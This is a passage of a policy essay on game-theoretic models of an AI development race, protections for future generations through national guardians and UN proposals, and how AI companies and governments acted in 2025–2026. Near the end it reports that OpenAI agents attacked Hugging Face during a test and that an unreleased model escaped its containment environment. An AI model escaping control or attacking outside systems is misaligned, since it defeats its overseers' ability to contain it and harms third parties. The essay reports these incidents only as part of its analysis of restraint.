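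Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if Americans keep describing AI development as a race. Such talk would change little in a prisoner's dilemma, where both states would race anyway, but in an assurance game it could start a race that neither side wanted.

### Once a race has begun

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result by assuming that the race is already under way. Two actors are deciding when to deploy an AI system worth V. With probability π it works safely, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D. Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost, I, while the follower receives a share, S, of the system's value. Their expected payoffs are:

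Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether an actor leads or follows, so it cancels out when the actor compares the two. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better whenever V > I/π. But the leader expects a net gain only if V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because actors there deploy a system despite expecting a net loss.

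For example, let I be 8, π 80 per cent and D 100. Each actor wants to deploy first as soon as V passes 10, although deployment is worth the risk only if V is above 35. If giving more weight to future people raises D to 1,000, each actor still wants to deploy first at 10, but V must now exceed 260 to justify the risk. The range in which racing is a mistake therefore grows from 10–35 to 10–260.

Tan's result matches a special case of the two-state game, in which the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no risk, so q equals p. Holding back then does not reduce the risk, so any disadvantage from being left behind is a reason to race.

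The weak point in Tan's argument is the assumption that holding back has no effect on the rival. He compares leading and following at the same moment, so if one actor waits, its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. But safety improves with time in his model, so if one actor's waiting led the other to wait too, the eventual launch would be safer and the size of D would matter again.

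Tan contrasts his result with a model of the period before a race begins, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Fear of catastrophe may therefore do more to prevent a race than to stop one. Tan also doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow an existing race, unless it led governments to change what the winner gains or loses.

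Sharing the prize is one such change. In the example with D at 100, giving the follower about 42 per cent of the system's value would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both actors together. An equal split would remove the reason to go first. Less enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, as does a smaller advantage for the winner in Roussel and colleagues' model. All three models support making defeat less damaging to the loser, though they differ on whether the danger itself deters anyone.

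Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice what a catastrophe would cost each actor to remove the suicide region completely, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. A smaller deposit would still make early deployment less attractive.

### Disagreement about the risk

The example so far assumes that both states hold the same beliefs about the danger, but expert estimates differ enormously. With L at 100 and W at 10, a state that trusts its rival holds back only if it puts p above 10 per cent. Most of Hinton's range of 10 to 20 per cent is above that threshold, while LeCun's figure of under 0.01 per cent is far below it. Raising L to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. Many more people would then favour restraint, but a government that agreed with LeCun would still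 race.

The least worried party can decide the outcome for everyone. In a hypothetical case, state A believes the risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent if one state races and 18 per cent if both do, while state B puts these risks at 5 and 10 per cent. B races whatever A does. A would hold back if B did, but since B races, A does better by racing too. Both race, although A's leaders expect an 18 per cent risk of catastrophe. If A's leaders put the risks at 15 and 30 per cent instead, they hold back and B races alone. To avoid a race, the two governments would have to agree more closely on the size of the risk. Better communication about intentions would not help, since A is already right about what B will do.

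With more parties, it becomes more likely that one of them will be too optimistic and go ahead. The outcome then depends on that party's judgement, even if the average judgement is sensible. Bostrom and two co-authors call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each party independently has a 10 per cent chance of underrating the danger enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent with two parties, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

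The number of competitors that matter is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. Roussel and colleagues model only two players because few countries have the computing power and skilled people to compete. Two players seems the better description for now, but Rendall and colleagues expect improved algorithms to eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

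They also point out that a single state can help everyone by finding a way to control advanced AI and sharing the method. No state wants its rivals to lose control. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is most valuable when states are going to race anyway. If they are holding back out of fear, a partial solution might give them enough confidence to start racing.

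Another kind of disagreement is about who is safer. Tan considers an actor that believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Deploying first then seems to protect the world from the rival's system, an extra benefit that he calls the "saviour premium" and calculates as

D × (π_self − π_rival).

In the earlier example with D at 100, an actor that puts its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75 per cent deploys when V passes 3.75 instead of 10. With D at 1,000, it would deploy even a system worth nothing, just to stop its rival from going first. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies.

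Concern for future people may not lead to restraint. Two governments could both care deeply about later generations and race harder as a result, if each believed it was the more careful developer. At most one of them could be right, so independent safety tests that both accepted might slow them down more than further warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

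Even parties that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be may fail to prevent it if they don't know how much restraint is enough. Economists have studied this problem in experiments about climate change, where warming past a certain level might cause sudden and severe damage.

An invented example shows why the uncertainty matters. Ten countries will each lose 20 unless together they contribute 100 units of effort, and each unit costs its contributor 1. If nine of them contribute 10 units each, the tenth can avoid a loss of 20 at a cost of 10, so it has good reason to contribute. If the required total is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, each extra unit within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 2 to the ten countries together but only 0.2 to the contributor, which is less than the unit's cost of 1, so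 every country wants the others to contribute more but does not want to do so itself.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea with groups of players who could avoid a catastrophe by acting together. When the players knew the threshold for catastrophe, collective action was "virtually assured". Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference. But when the players did not know the threshold, they faced a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

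The amount of uncertainty also matters. In the invented example, if the required total is known to within 10 units, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 2 to the country that contributes it, so contributing is worthwhile for each country. Theory therefore predicts that cooperation will succeed when the range of uncertainty is narrower than a critical width and fail when it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found strong support for it, with behaviour changing sharply around the critical width.

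*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a similar result from a separate experiment. Every group succeeded when its members knew the exact threshold, and uncertainty generally made success less likely. The effect was strongest when players did not know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

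Nobody knows how capable an advanced AI system must become before its developers can no longer control it, and there are no agreed probabilities for the possible answers. This resembles the conditions in which the groups did worst. The comparison is loose because climate damage depends on the total emissions of all countries, whereas one AI developer could cause a catastrophe while everyone else held back, and because the players had far less to lose than a government would.

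A developer that decides one step at a time whether to continue can accept a large total risk, because the risk of each step is small. Suppose that a hundred steps of progress remain and that one of them, nobody knows which, will cause a catastrophe in which each of two states loses 100. A state that gains 2 from each step will take the first, because the risk is only 1 per cent. It will keep going until the risk of the next step reaches 2 per cent, which happens after fifty safe steps. Overall, it accepts a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. If its leaders knew which step was dangerous, they would stop just before it, and so would their rivals.

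Better knowledge of where the danger begins could therefore make restraint much easier. Knowing who is ahead has less predictable effects. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge usually makes a disaster more likely. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race as long as the rival is far from being able to deploy. But if monitoring reveals that one side is about to finish, the other may rush to deploy an unsafe system while it can still win.

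## Why each generation protects the next too little, and who could speak for future people

Rival states can bargain with each other and punish broken promises. People born two hundred years from now can do neither, although they may have the most to lose. An agreement that ended the race between states would therefore restrain states only as much as living people want, which may be less than future people need.

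### Modest benefits now, severe costs later

In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, Gardiner (2022) explains this shortfall with a deliberately simple model of the "tyranny of the contemporary" in its purest form. Groups of people, G1, G2, G3 and so on, live one after another without overlapping. Each group cares only about its own time, and its actions can affect later groups but never earlier ones. Each can choose "front-loaded" activities, which bring it a modest benefit and leave severe harms to its successors. Gardiner expects every group to choose them. The harms build up, because G4 has to bear what G1, G2 and G3 each left behind.

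A made-up example shows why the problem is so hard to escape. Suppose the activity gives each group 1 unit and takes 3 from every later group. If every group goes ahead, G1 ends up with 1, G2 with −2 and G4 with −8. If every group held back, they would all have 0, which is better for everyone except G1. But G1 comes first, so it would only lose a unit by holding back. G2 may wish G1 had held back, but it can't undo the damage. Holding back would leave G2 with −3 instead of −2, so it goes ahead too, and every later group does the same for the same reason.

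Two states in a prisoner's dilemma can both benefit from a treaty, but the earlier generation, G1, could not benefit from a treaty with the later one, G2. Reciprocity fails too, because G2 cannot reward or punish people who are already dead. *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations* (Caney 2022) credits Malta's delegation to the 1992 UN conference on environment and development with stating the problem clearly. Future people are "downstream" of present decisions and "mute" in present politics, and have nothing to bargain with because nothing they do will affect us.

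Real generations overlap, which makes some exchange possible. Young workers pay for the pensions of older people, and parents care what happens to their children. This makes the problem less severe than the model implies for the next generation or two, but someone born in 2250 cannot trade with anyone alive today.

The model applies even to people who are not selfish, because a group whose members make great sacrifices for one another but care only about their own time would still pass the costs on. Gardiner thinks that any acceptable ethical theory must condemn clear cases of this behaviour, and that political institutions should guard against it permanently, as constitutions protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority.

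He also suspects that people who benefit from passing burdens on to later generations will describe the problem in ways that hide what they are doing. His example is the common description of climate change as a prisoner's dilemma between countries, which assumes that each government already looks after its citizens' interests far into the future and only has trouble cooperating with other governments. Models of an AI race can contain the same hidden assumption in the loss they assign to a catastrophe. If governments count only the living when they estimate that loss, a treaty that gets them to cooperate will still neglect future people.

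### How well the model fits AI

Much of the damage from today's carbon emissions will arrive after the people responsible have died. An AI catastrophe could come within years and kill the people who took the risk, so they have a stronger selfish reason for caution than carbon emitters do.

Some neglect of AI risk therefore has little to do with conflict between generations. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, lists other causes of political short-termism, including frequent elections, short budget periods and a fast media cycle. A politician who ignores a danger ten years away neglects today's voters as well as the unborn. A representative for future generations would be an indirect remedy for the neglect of today's voters, since they can already vote.

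But people alive today may give a danger too little weight even when it threatens them too. In an earlier example, launching superintelligence after eight months was best for the people then alive, while waiting about 29 years gave humanity its best chance of survival.

The difference arises because people alive now might die while waiting for better medicine. Someone born in 2150 would probably have that medicine whether the launch came in 2035 or 2045, so they would lose little from a ten-year delay but could lose everything from a failed launch. Hurrying therefore resembles a front-loaded activity, except that its benefit is more than modest. A person with a fatal disease may gain decades of life. Gardiner's judgement on generations that harm others for a small gain doesn't settle whether people may take such a risk to save their own lives.

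The model fits best where harm builds up gradually. Governments and companies might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because this is convenient and profitable, until people could no longer take control back. The generations that did this would enjoy the benefits and leave later ones without control. A dictatorship kept in power by AI would also mostly harm later people, because it could last so long. Extinction fits less well, since it leaves no later group to suffer the harm, and some of the moral views discussed earlier deny that unborn people lose anything by it.

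### Why protection has to last

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model, which he credits to Ord, to work out how much it helps to make one century safer. The model assumes that every century of human life is equally valuable, that the risk of extinction, r, is the same in each century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. Counting only the centuries that humanity survives, the expected length of the future is

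(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r centuries.

If r is 20 per cent, humanity can expect four more centuries. If people remove all of this century's risk but leave later risk unchanged, humanity is certain to survive this century and can still expect four more after it, a gain of one century. The gain is also one century if r is 1 per cent, because in both cases later generations face the same risk as before. The next table extends the calculation to protection that lasts for various lengths of time.

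| Risk of extinction | Expected future, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4 |
| None this century, then 20% in every later century | 5 |
| 1% for 5 centuries, then 20% | 8.7 |
| 1% for 10 centuries, then 20% | 13.1 |
| 1% for 100 centuries, then 20% | 64.2 |
| 1% in every century | 99 |

Even a mediocre measure, if it lasts, is worth more than a perfect one that protects only this century. Halving the risk in every century from 20 to 10 per cent would raise the expected future from four centuries to nine. Lasting protection has a greater advantage if later centuries are better than earlier ones. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the twentieth is worth twenty times as much, and so on. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, the future is then worth 20 centuries like the present. Removing this century's risk raises that to 25, while permanently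 holding the risk at 1 per cent raises it to 9,900.

So, on these assumptions, a treaty that slows AI for ten years and then expires is worth far less than an institution that later generations keep. But they have to want to keep it. Suppose an institution holds the risk at 1 per cent, and at the end of each century there is a one-in-ten chance that people abolish it for good and the risk returns to 20 per cent. The expected future falls from 99 centuries to about 13. If the chance of abolition is one in two, it falls to about six, barely better than removing the risk once.

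Thorstad doubts that anyone can arrange protection on the longest timescales. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants that an international institution might last for several centuries, but questions whether we can expect its successors to be at work millions of years from now. The highest estimates of the value of safety work depend on survival over such periods. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk in each century below about two in a million.

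Founders Pledge is more hopeful that institutions can last for centuries, though it calculates that even a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent would leave humanity less than a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. As evidence of such longevity, it cites Iceland's parliament, founded in 930; Al-Azhar University, founded in 970; and a Japanese temple-building firm that its founder's descendants managed for more than 1,400 years. But these are rare survivors, and they served people who were alive at the time, whereas an institution that restrained AI for the sake of later generations would require each generation to give something up.

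One-off restraint is worth much more if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and would fall to 1 per cent afterwards regardless, the expected future is 80 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds 20. Advanced AI might create such a period if a society that introduced it safely then faced little further danger. But the danger might return with every more capable system and every new developer. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported.

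One-off restraint may be very valuable even if Thorstad is probably right. In an online discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, one reader objects that Thorstad pays too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. This is a reasonable objection. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent for good, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it will drop to 0.01 per cent after this century. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 200 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the less likely case. People disagree about whether such a small chance should govern policy, but the simple model alone can't show that a temporary pause has little value.

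### What people do when the benefit goes to others

Experiments give some idea of how people behave when restraint helps only their successors. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues put participants into groups of five, each called a generation. Each generation received a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next generation if the five took no more than 50 units in total; otherwise, later generations got nothing. After each generation, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing.

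Most participants (68 per cent) took a fair share of 10 units or less, whereas selfish players would take 20, since nobody later could reward or punish them. Even so, of 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two pools were refilled for the third generation and none for the fourth. One greedy member could be enough to cause this, because four people taking 10 units and one taking 20 take 60 in total.

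Hauser and colleagues then changed the rule. Each of the five members voted for an amount, and all received the median (middle) vote. Twenty new pools survived through every generation. Three moderate voters could now overrule two greedy ones, and people no longer had to fear that others would exploit their restraint. The share of participants who chose 10 units or less rose to 88 per cent.

Groups did much worse in a further version, where the vote bound only three of the five members and the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues also used the participants' decisions to simulate thousands of longer games. In these, 84 per cent of the pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, against 1.5 per cent when it bound only three members. An agreement on AI that left out some of the leading developers would have a similar weakness.

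Restraint also became harder when players had to give up more. Each cut of ten percentage points in the share a generation could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 points. Living people who had to forgo years of medical progress would give up far more than any player did.

Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues published a less encouraging result in 2013, in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Groups cooperated less as the reward for success shifted from the players to later people. The two findings are compatible. Many people will give up something for strangers who come after them, but they care more about themselves, and a good rule can make better use of their willingness to give.

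The voting rule did not create that willingness, since a selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool. Hauser and colleagues also imposed the rule on every generation in the experiment, so none could repeal it, whereas generations outside the laboratory can abolish the institutions they inherit.

### What happened to national guardians

Several parliaments have created bodies to represent future people. The table draws mainly on *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024), which compares these bodies to see which lasted and why.

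| Body | Main powers | What became of it | Possible effect on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Committee for the Future (1993) | Studies long-term issues, including technology, and responds to government reports on the future | Has lasted longest | Could put AI risk on parliament's agenda |
| Israel, Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Could propose bills and in effect block them | Ended after its first five-year term | Could have opposed a law that loosened controls on AI |
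| Hungary, Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Investigated complaints and could call for a halt to activities that harmed the environment | Lost its separate office and most of its powers within four years | None, unless AI harmed the environment |
| Wales, Future Generations Commissioner (2016) | Reviews public bodies' work on sustainable development and makes recommendations to them | Still at work | Could question how Welsh public bodies use AI |

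The two most powerful offices disappeared or shrank soonest. Hungary's commissioner handled more than 200 substantial cases a year and won many of them. After the Fidesz party came to power, it drafted a new constitution that merged the office with three others and cut its budget. Israel's parliament let its commission lapse, officially to save money, though some members said the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Finland's committee, made up of 17 members of parliament from all parties, cannot block anything, but the government has tended to accept its recommendations.

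Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians will remove an institution that is given too much power too early, but that an institution they can tolerate is too weak to make the changes future people need. They advise Britain to begin with a body that monitors laws, does research and gives advice.

The evidence for this rule is thin, because it comes from a handful of countries and a party rewriting the whole constitution might have weakened any independent office that could obstruct it. Limited powers also don't guarantee survival. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission could only advise and criticise, and the government abolished it in 2010. Jones and colleagues note that it had no independent basis in law. They also attribute the survival of some bodies to support from several political parties and from civil society, which may matter as much as limited powers.

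Wales has kept its commissioner. The office is statutory and can advise public bodies and review their compliance with the law, according to *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a policy brief by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo for the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington. The Welsh act covers 44 public bodies and gives the commissioner no authority over private AI developers.

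Among the bodies Jones and colleagues studied, only Israel's had a mandate that expressly covered dangers from new technology. The notes to its founding law mentioned genetic engineering and other technological developments. But its power over bills would have done little to stop a company from building a dangerous AI system if the company needed no new law to do so. Hungary's body could call for a halt to harmful activity, which is closer to what restraining AI development would require, but that power covered only the environment.

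A guardian with similar power over AI would be less needed when living people's own interests already favoured a pause, because other politicians could make the case without it. It would matter most when it demanded a longer delay than living people wanted for their own sake, perhaps decades instead of a year or two, but that is also when they would have the strongest reason to abolish it.

### A global constitutional convention

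Gardiner thinks national offices and bodies devoted to a single issue are too limited for a permanent and worldwide threat. He proposes a global constitutional convention focused on future generations. It would recommend new institutions, or changes to existing ones, and would work under guidelines that include the following:

- It would consider a very broad range of issues, not only climate change.
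- It would aim at permanent institutions with continuing authority.
- People expected to live in different periods would each have their own representatives, reaching centuries ahead and probably millennia.
- The convention and other major institutions would be accountable to each other.

Gardiner leaves open how the convention would come about and who would sit in it, but he expects that national governments would have to accept serious limits on their authority. He also argues that narrower proposals would end up recreating the convention. For example, if every country gave future people a chamber in its parliament, those chambers would have to coordinate on global threats, and a common forum of their delegates would look much like the convention he wants.

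The philosopher Anja Karnein also wants better protection for future people, but thinks Gardiner goes too far. One of her objections is that a body with an open-ended mandate might lose its focus, or let present people's ideas about future interests override the real interests of citizens today. She adds that living people have only the present in which to make themselves heard. Gardiner replies that every institution can be biased or exceed its powers, and that checks and openness help. Living people can also overturn a decision that harms them, which future people cannot do.

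His reply is right about who holds the power, but someone would still have to interpret what future people want. One representative might demand a long pause to prevent extinction. Another might want a democracy to build superintelligence first, to keep a dictatorship from entrenching itself. Both would be speaking for the same unborn people, who could not correct either of them. A representative could at least point out that the most urgent reason for hurrying is to save people who would otherwise die soon, which gives later generations no reason to accept the risk.

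Karnein also argues that people already know roughly which policies could do lasting and devastating harm, so bodies with specific goals would be more promising than a general convention. Gardiner answers that this leaves too much to chance. Researchers discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely through luck, and extensive research on existential risk is recent. For AI, Karnein's approach has a practical advantage, because people have already identified the danger and a body devoted to it could begin work sooner. A general convention would be more useful for dangers that nobody has identified yet.

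Karnein's most interesting objection is that future people will be able to govern themselves. She makes an exception for policies that would permanently force them to spend most of their creative energy avoiding a disaster their predecessors caused. Gardiner thinks this exception is too narrow. He imagines a "squandering generation" that inherits a thriving society and runs it down for its own leisure and consumption. It leaves its successors much poorer, in a more polluted world, but stops just short of her threshold. He finds this outrageous and believes it also betrays the earlier generations who built what the squanderers consume.

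The dispute over the threshold matters less for advanced AI than for ordinary waste. If AI destroyed people's ability to govern themselves, those people would not have their time at all. Karnein's wording fits this case awkwardly, since people under permanent but comfortable AI rule might spend no energy on avoiding disaster. But she is concerned with choices that disenfranchise later generations, and permanent AI rule would disenfranchise them. Either view can therefore justify an institution to prevent such rule.

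The convention is very unlikely to affect decisions about AI in the next few years. Governments would first have to agree to hold it, then accept its recommendations, and then set up whatever it proposed, while companies kept developing more capable systems. A convention might still help to keep protection in place over several centuries, the timescale on which lasting institutions are most valuable according to the arithmetic.

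### Representatives at the United Nations

Caney compares ten more modest proposals, most of them for the UN. He judges them by whether they would be effective, whether they would be politically legitimate, whether they would treat living people justly and respect their liberty, and whether they could be adopted. The proposals include a high commissioner for future generations, a commission with members from rich and poor countries, and an agency modelled on UNICEF, the UN's children's fund.

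The development economist Frances Stewart suggests building future people's interests into existing bodies, with a representative for them in the UN Security Council and a unit for them in every specialised agency. The Council can impose binding sanctions, so a representative there might matter for AI if the Council ever took up the subject. But without a veto, the representative could do little about a permanent member that was racing to develop AI.

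Guterres has proposed turning the UN Trusteeship Council, which once supervised former colonies and has been inactive since 1994, into a forum that would act on behalf of future generations. Caney asks what would motivate its members to serve people who can never thank them or vote them out, and what power the members would have. Both questions apply to any guardian of future people. Advice can help a government that wants to protect the future but does not know how, though it may have no effect on one with other priorities.

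A more powerful guardian would be more effective but harder to create. Caney takes this point from Scott Barrett, who observed that ambitious environmental treaties tend to attract fewer members. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in national parliaments, except that states can stop a strong UN body before it is created.

Caney also considers a global citizens' assembly, whose members would be chosen at random from the whole world. Supporters expect them to treat the future more fairly than politicians do, because they do not need votes or money from companies. Organisers tried a version in 2021, when a hundred randomly selected people issued a declaration at the start of the climate negotiations in Glasgow. An assembly on AI could publicly question governments about the risks they were accepting. But it could not stop a developer, and its members, being alive today, would have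 their own reasons to want AI's benefits soon.

On 22 September 2024 the UN's 193 member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to a larger agreement, the Pact for the Future. Yusuf and colleagues say that governments had never before debated in detail what a commitment to later generations involved. One aim of the pact's second annex, the Global Digital Compact, is better international governance of AI. The Declaration is not legally binding, so it gives nobody the power to delay an AI system.

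Yusuf and colleagues find that nobody had yet tried to connect the two annexes, although the same governments had adopted both. They recommend a Global AI Foresight Network, which would help international organisations look for early signs of danger, imagine several possible futures and plan policies that would work in all of them. Better foresight would help governments that underrate the risk, but it would do much less for those that already see the danger and race because they expect a rival to.

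The UN envoy is less established so far. Guterres proposed a special envoy for future generations in *Our Common Agenda* in 2021. Caney thought this might be easier to achieve than a high commissioner, because the General Assembly would not have to create the post. Yusuf and colleagues list the appointment of an envoy among UN measures, but they do not name anyone who holds the post. Gardiner calls relying on an envoy or a high commissioner "woefully inadequate", though possibly useful for a time. An envoy could press governments to explain how they had weighed the interests of later generations before allowing a dangerous AI system, but governments could decline to answer.

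Representation inside the states that host the leading developers could have a more direct effect. Caney ends with a similar point about climate policy. The political scientists he cites attribute the failure to act less to free riding between countries than to conflict within them, between groups that profit from fossil fuels and groups that suffer from climate change. An office for future people in Washington or Beijing, with a say in decisions about advanced AI, could make its government count a catastrophe as a greater loss. In the two-state game, the race ended only when both governments did so, so an office in one capital would need a counterpart in the other.

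## What governments and AI companies have done under competition

Models of racing states and short-sighted generations predict that the builders of advanced AI will hold back too little. Events in 2025 and 2026 tested that prediction, because the heads of several companies said publicly that development was moving too fast and then had to decide what to do about it. Governments mostly left the decision to them, and some did slow down, usually for weeks.

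### What competitors stand to gain

Leading American developers have little room to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says they are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors have also funded rapid progress. Elon Musk's company xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*), and Anthropic made its stock market debut in November 2026. Customers add to the pressure. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was using so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

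President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A leader who believes this puts a very high value on winning, and in the race models a large prize makes racing attractive. Elections also encourage racing, because American presidents serve four-year terms and members of the House of Representatives serve two, and faster growth can help them at the next vote. China's leaders don't face such elections, but American limits on the chips they can buy give them their own reason to catch up.

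### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has given the clearest evidence that competition weakens restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules dating from 2023, committed the company to stop training any model that reached a dangerous level of ability unless adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet, so it dropped the commitment before any rival had forced the choice.

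When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
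- Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about safety.
- One company could not supply some of the safeguards alone. RAND considers its strictest standard for protecting a model against theft by the most capable states "currently not possible".

The first reason resembles the problem in the climate experiments, where cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger began. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

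The new policy still promises delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models. These are, roughly, models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a comparable cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. The first situation is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

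Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. As long as leads last only a few months, the first promise will seldom apply, and a single competitor can prevent the second from applying. If each of four rivals independently had a 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be only 66 per cent.

The rewrite did not make Anthropic's existing models less safe. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company lowered none of the safeguards already in place. But the blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges by AI companies worthless. This could make a later agreement harder to reach, since a company is less likely to hold back if it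 doubts that its rivals will keep their promises.

### What governments have required

Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks little more than its reputation.

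OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted voluntary safety policies within months of Anthropic publishing its first, and Anthropic says these policies helped shape early AI law. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. This is an achievement for voluntary action, but requiring a company to publish a safety plan does not limit how fast it may develop AI.

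Federal policy may change after the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Trump's Republican Party lost ground. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing. At the end of that month, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to test models and submit to audits.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
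4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.
5. Rules would control the pace of progress at the frontier.

He wants this law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed. It would reduce the disadvantage that a careful American company faces at home, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Anyone who opposes restraint for fear of China would therefore have the same reason to oppose the law.

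### Companies that slowed down anyway

OpenAI's conduct is harder to square with the claim that incentives keep companies from showing restraint. In July 2026, a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. After internal safety tests, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, later said that the September suspension had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according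 to *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (Infobae, 2026).

Altman also told his staff in September that OpenAI might arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals. Soon afterwards, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase he uses to mean slower progress, not a halt. He proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

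Amodei's rivals responded warmly but promised less than he had asked for. Altman agreed with him about the pace and said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right" but proposed no policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto. None of them offered to slow down by a specific amount. Amodei had warned that companies would find some useful forms of coordination legally difficult without government support, and Trump had refused to slow development.

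In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", and they would be almost half of a three-month lead. But he had written in September that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. In one of Bostrom's cases, the best pause for people alive today was 1.3 years, about 11 times as long as six weeks.

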